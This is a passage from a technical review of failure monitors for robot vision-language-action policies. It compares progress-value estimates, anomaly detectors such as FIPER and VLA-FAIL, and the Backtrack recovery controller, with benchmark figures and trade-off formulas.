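The recovery score in the earlier table is the average of the three rows. GPT-6.1 Sol's 32.5% is about twice the score of random values, but almost all of its advantage comes from runs where the robot tried to recover. When the robot carried on without correcting the error, the model did no better than chance.

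These uncorrected errors are partly a matter of definition. Suppose a robot has to pack five objects, drops one on the floor and then packs the rest. The share of packed objects rises after the error, but the chance of completing the whole task does not. GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate progress, so a rising value may be a correct answer to its prompt even though the test counts it as wrong. An engineer who wants to know whether the task can still succeed has to train or prompt the model to estimate the chance of success.

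This explanation does not cover failed recoveries, because the test stops before the robot moves on to its next subtask. GPT-6.1 Sol's value kept rising after 89% of successful corrections but fell after only 48% of failed ones. In one run, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 responded correctly to the error and to the attempted correction. When the correction failed, its value dropped briefly and then rose again, although the error remained.

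Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising an attempt to recover is different from recognising whether it worked. Several models' value estimates rose more reliably during a recovery attempt than they fell after the attempt failed. They suggest training on examples of failure and recovery that teach the model whether a correction restored the task, so that the value continues to reflect whatever is still unresolved.

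A rebound in the value estimate is worse for a monitor than a late fall, because it can cancel a correct alarm. One safeguard is to keep the alarm on until a separate check confirms the repair, for example that the dropped object is back in the gripper. Requiring a long run of low values before raising the alarm would make the problem worse.

People steered the robots by hand in every trajectory in the benchmark, so the failures may look different from those of an autonomous policy, which might tremble or repeat the same movement. The tests also use complete recordings and set no alarm threshold, so they don't measure false-alarm rates or show whether a large model could answer quickly enough to stop a moving arm.

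### Monitors that use no value estimate

Several monitors for learned robot policies detect unusual behaviour instead of estimating progress. One is FIPER, from Römer and colleagues, described earlier. Sentinel, from Agia and colleagues, has a component called STAC that checks whether successive plans agree, and it also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. SAFE trains a small classifier on a policy's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. Because SAFE predicts failure from the robot's current situation, it is closer to a value estimate than the other two.

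*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) presents a monitor that needs no examples of failure and very little computing time. A robot policy usually plans a series of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The monitor's first part, ACC, measures how much the overlapping plans disagree relative to the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the robot is threading a needle than when it is crossing a table. The second part, LLMD, uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare the policy's internal features with those from its training data.

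Replanning is sometimes harmless, so ACC averages its score over time. Each new plan contributes only 10% to the average, so after a lasting jump in disagreement, the average takes seven plans to rise by half of the jump. LLMD needs no averaging and usually reacts earlier, but it is less accurate. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on LIBERO-Plus, a large set of simulated tasks with changed conditions. ACE is the part of FIPER that measures uncertainty about actions. In the table, higher precision-recall area and lower detection time are better. Detection time combines speed with precision and counts a missed failure as detected at the very end.

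| Detector | X-VLA: precision-recall area | X-VLA: detection time | π0.5: precision-recall area | π0.5: detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

STAC was the most accurate detector for X-VLA and the least accurate for π0.5. An engineer therefore can't assume that the best monitor for one policy will suit another, even on the same tasks. (The scores themselves are not comparable between policies, because the precision-recall area also depends on how often each policy fails.)

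Across six real-world tasks with about 80 runs per policy, VLA-FAIL was usually among the three best methods. Combining two signals can still make detection worse. On a kitchen task with π0.5, ACC alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99, but adding the weaker LLMD lowered it to 0.74. VLA-FAIL's main advantage is speed, since it made the policies only 1% to 2% slower, while ACE and STAC each needed 32 sampled plans at every step and could not keep up with the robot.

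Römer and colleagues chose the opposite rule, raising an alarm only when both of FIPER's signals are high. In their tests with constant thresholds, raising an alarm when either signal was high detected 93% of failures but also flagged 57% of successful runs. The better rule depends on whether the two signals tend to miss the same failures or produce the same false alarms. When Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with STAC on five tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 78%, against 68% for STAC, and detected failures earlier. STAC tends to flag a choice between two equally good plans as a possible failure, which worsened its performance on tasks such as stacking blocks in any order.

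Both studies left out Sentinel's vision-language model, and Seligmann and colleagues used only part of FIPER. Neither study included a progress value like those in RoboValue, so there is no direct evidence on which kind of monitor is better.

The two kinds miss different failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can overlook a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, since its features and plans may look normal. A progress value could detect the stop, because the value would stop changing, but it would be less reliable for the ignored instruction. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol successful runs with the correct instruction and four altered versions, it gave the correct one the largest gain in only 47% of runs, compared with 21% for random values. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 scored about 1%, largely because it often gave the same value whatever the instruction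 was, so it could report success for a robot that had moved the wrong object.

### What an alarm is worth

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested a simple response to predicted failure on three vision-language-action policies. When the estimated chance of failure passes a threshold, a controller called Backtrack pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged policy try again. Backtrack cannot put displaced objects back, though it reopens the gripper if it reverses past the point where the arm grasped something.

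The estimate comes from a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input and adds less than 1% to the policy's size. Landeg and Tambe train it on the policy's own runs, labelling every frame with the final outcome. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, one minus its output estimates the policy's value. But the training sample gives successes and failures equal weight, so the output overstates the risk. Because only 4.8% of π0.5's runs in the training pool failed, a threshold as high as 0.99 is less extreme than it looks. If the network were otherwise well calibrated, an output of 0.99 would correspond to a real risk of about 83%, and an output of 0.90 to about 31%. These figures ignore that failed runs usually contain more frames.

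Backtrack raised the success rate of all three policies on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with many steps. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The policies had the same step limit with and without Backtrack, and backward movements counted towards it, so these gains did not come from extra time. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain. It was 1.6 percentage points over all five seeds, but only 0.7 on the two that Landeg and Tambe had not used to choose the settings.

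At least some of the flagged runs were recoverable, because the same policy succeeded from an earlier arm position. The remaining failures may include irrecoverable states, but they may equally have needed a different strategy or someone to put an object back.

#### When false alarms are cheap

Landeg and Tambe summarise the trade-off in a formula. If a share F of runs would fail and a share S would succeed, and the response rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

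cF − bS

SmolVLA has only 1.6 successes for every failure on LIBERO-Long, so the response can spoil some successes and still raise the overall success rate. On a set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, or 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. Backtrack mostly had a small effect on the three sets of shorter tasks, and the success rate fell slightly in three of the nine comparisons.

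The fraction b differs from the false-alarm rate because a run can survive an unnecessary interruption. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, Backtrack intervened in 33.7% of runs, although only 14.7% fail without it. Even if the alarm caught every run that was going to fail, at least 19% of runs must have been interrupted unnecessarily. The success rate still rose by 7 percentage points. Moving the arm back and trying again evidently does little harm to a run that was going well, but stopping the robot and calling a person wastes time on every false alarm.

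The same alarm can help or hurt, depending on how the robot responds. With a threshold of 0.90, π0.5's success rate rose by 0.8 points when the arm always moved back 50 steps. It fell by 1.9 points when the arm instead kept moving back until the estimated risk was low, for up to 150 steps. Landeg and Tambe suggest the longer movements used up too much of the available time, but their experiments don't rule out other causes.

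In a separate test on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, the network flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes at a threshold of 0.99, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. At 0.90, it flagged 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes, or about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones. Lowering the threshold therefore adds about 22 correct alarms and 108 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on b and c, which can only be measured by letting the robot act on the alarms.

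Returning to an earlier position helps less when the arm has to move there. In MetaWorld, a second set of simulated tasks, the arm can jump back instantly. With SmolVLA, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 points when the arm had to move back. The jump is faster and more exact, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

Landeg and Tambe ran all their tests in simulation. On a real table, an arm that reverses blindly could knock over a glass it had just passed. They also did not compare Backtrack with a controller that moves the arm back at random moments. Some policies might benefit from any second attempt, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the quality of the warning.

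#### Using the value only in training

A value estimate can also improve a robot during training without being used at run time. Physical Intelligence used the value network for π\*0.6 to mark which recorded actions turned out better than expected. The finished policy favours such actions without needing the value network. RePO-VLA, a method from May 2026, also uses no value estimate at run time. Such designs are attractive because a wrong estimate cannot interrupt a good run, and engineers can test the finished policy before anyone relies on it.

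Errors in the value estimate can still do damage, but during training rather than while the robot runs. Liu and colleagues warn that if values rise after a failed correction, a policy could learn to repeat corrections that don't work. A robot without a monitor also can't call for help when it meets a situation its training did not prepare it for.
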